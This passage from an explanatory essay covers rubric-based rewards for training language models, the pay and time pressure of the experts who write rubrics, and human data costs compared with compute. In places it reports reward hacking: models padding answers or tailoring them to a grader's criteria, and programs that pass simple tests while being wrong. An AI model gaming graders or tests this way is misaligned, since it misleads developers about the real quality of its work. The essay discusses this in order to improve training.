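Adding penalties to a rubric may not be enough to improve results. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about mistakes to avoid, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that the model-written penalties were too vague, because predicting how a model will go wrong takes experience. The test may also have missed some of the benefit because it gave more weight to what an answer included.

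*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. This should make it harder for the model to tailor answers to individual criteria, but padding would still raise the score if the grader favors it on most of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts, though neither approach adds criteria that nobody has thought of.

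### What experts know but don't write

Experts often recognise a bad answer without being able to list in advance everything that would make it bad. The confident tone of the bicarbonate answer might alarm a doctor, even though no criterion mentions tone. Preference labels can capture such reactions because the doctor only has to choose between two answers.

The HealthBench experiment gives this objection some support. Model-written rubrics gained 3.9 points when the model had a good reference answer, so the answers contained useful knowledge that the model didn't otherwise turn into criteria. But having doctors write the rubrics didn't raise the score further. The doctors may have left out as much as the model did, or the test, which consists of doctors' criteria, may not measure what they left out.

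One remedy is to write criteria after seeing a model fail. Data companies ask workers for "stumpers" (requests that the current model can't handle), each with a rubric and an ideal answer. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) also uses experts to guide the criteria. Such rubrics target real weaknesses, but each one can take a skilled person hours to write and goes out of date as the model improves.

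### What experts are paid

Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit the people who write these rubrics. Most figures on their pay come from the companies themselves. The Swedish business site Dagens PS collected Mercor's own rates, which averaged $111 an hour. Mercor advertised $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company the average was about $125.

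The wider market pays much less. According to Mercor's own compilation of data from job sites, the average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. Dagens PS reports that the Finnish broadcaster Yle found a company that promised Swedish-speaking annotators €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described rates as low as €3.

Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to a New York Times report by Lora Kelley, reprinted in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $930 a week per contractor. At $111 an hour, this would be little more than eight hours of work, so the attractive hourly rate doesn't give the average contractor a full-time income.

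Bianet, a Turkish news site, puts Mercor's gross revenue at roughly $2 billion a year as of June 2026. That annual rate is projected from a shorter period and includes the money passed on to contractors. If contractors are paid $4 million a day, they would receive nearly three-quarters of it. Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue, according to Fast Company.

A rubric costs more than a preference label, but a developer can use it many times. If an expert spends an hour writing one for $111, and the model writes 16 answers to the question on each of five passes through the data, the rubric helps to grade 80 answers at about $1.39 each, plus the grader's computing costs. A crowd worker's comparison costs less, at $0.67, but few crowd workers could judge the bicarbonate dose.

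### Shorter task times

Time limits affect what these experts write. The reporter Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a story in The Verge and New York Magazine, which appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Nearly all described rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay as projects went on.

One of them, a retail specialist, had to write requests that a model couldn't handle. The time allowed per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to change her requests so that the chatbots couldn't answer them. She then had another chatbot check whether the text looked machine-written. All the data companies forbid this, because their customers are paying for human expertise. The customer received a label that appeared to come from an expert but was partly a model's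 work, and it hadn't gone through the checks that a developer would apply to AI feedback.

Another worker read instructions with the timer off and finished tasks unpaid for fear of being fired. Customers who plan the next project from the recorded hours will underestimate how long careful work takes.

Workers also had trouble finding out what the customer wanted. A communications specialist told Bianet that her rubrics kept changing and that team leaders rarely answered questions about the guidelines. Her project withheld pay for tasks that ran over the limit. A screenwriter, in an account excerpted by Longreads (2026), describes being hired for and dismissed from seven projects within about three months, sometimes midway through writing a rubric. Mercor replied that it tries to give as much notice as possible.

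This evidence comes from interviews with people who agreed to talk, and nobody has measured how many rubrics such pressure spoils. Annotators of road scenes reported the same pattern with quotas, but it may do more harm here because a flawed rubric affects the grade of every answer to that prompt.

### Human data compared with computing

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Daniel Kang and Yuxuan Zhu, compares the combined estimated 2024 revenues of the main labelling companies with the reported computing costs of training six leading models. The labelling total was about 3.1 times higher.

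The ratio probably overstates the share of human data in a developer's budget. The revenue comes from all of the companies' customers, whereas the computing figure covers only the final training runs of six models and leaves out failed runs, experiments and data-centre construction. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that they count only marginal costs. They also found that labelling costs had grown 88-fold in a year, but they attribute this largely to Mercor's rise from a very low base and don't expect it to continue.

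One estimate of labeling costs uses the example of MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model whose final training cost about $500,000 in computing and used about 140,000 examples. At an assumed $100 per example, human labels would have cost $14 million, 28 times the computing cost. MiniMax didn't report paying that much, and examples derived from another model would have been far cheaper.

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) ask what it would cost to pay the people who wrote all the text that models learn from. Developers seldom pay for that work, so the answer doesn't measure what they spend on labels.

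### Where a program can check the answer

In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid much of this expense. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, or run code against a set of tests, and so grade millions of attempts without a person or a grader model. Gunjal and colleagues describe this as a rubric with a single criterion.

People still have to supply problems with right answers or tests, but they may not need many. According to Zhu and Kang, SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, matched GPT-4o on that task after training on only 600 annotated examples. They estimate that the annotations would cost $60,000, compared with $360 for the computing, so each label still has to be good.

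An automatic check is also a partial specification. In the experiment on misleading evaluators, the programs that passed two simple tests but were otherwise wrong had met every criterion used in training. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps. It also describes a project that used automatic checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open questions, a combination that worked better than either alone.
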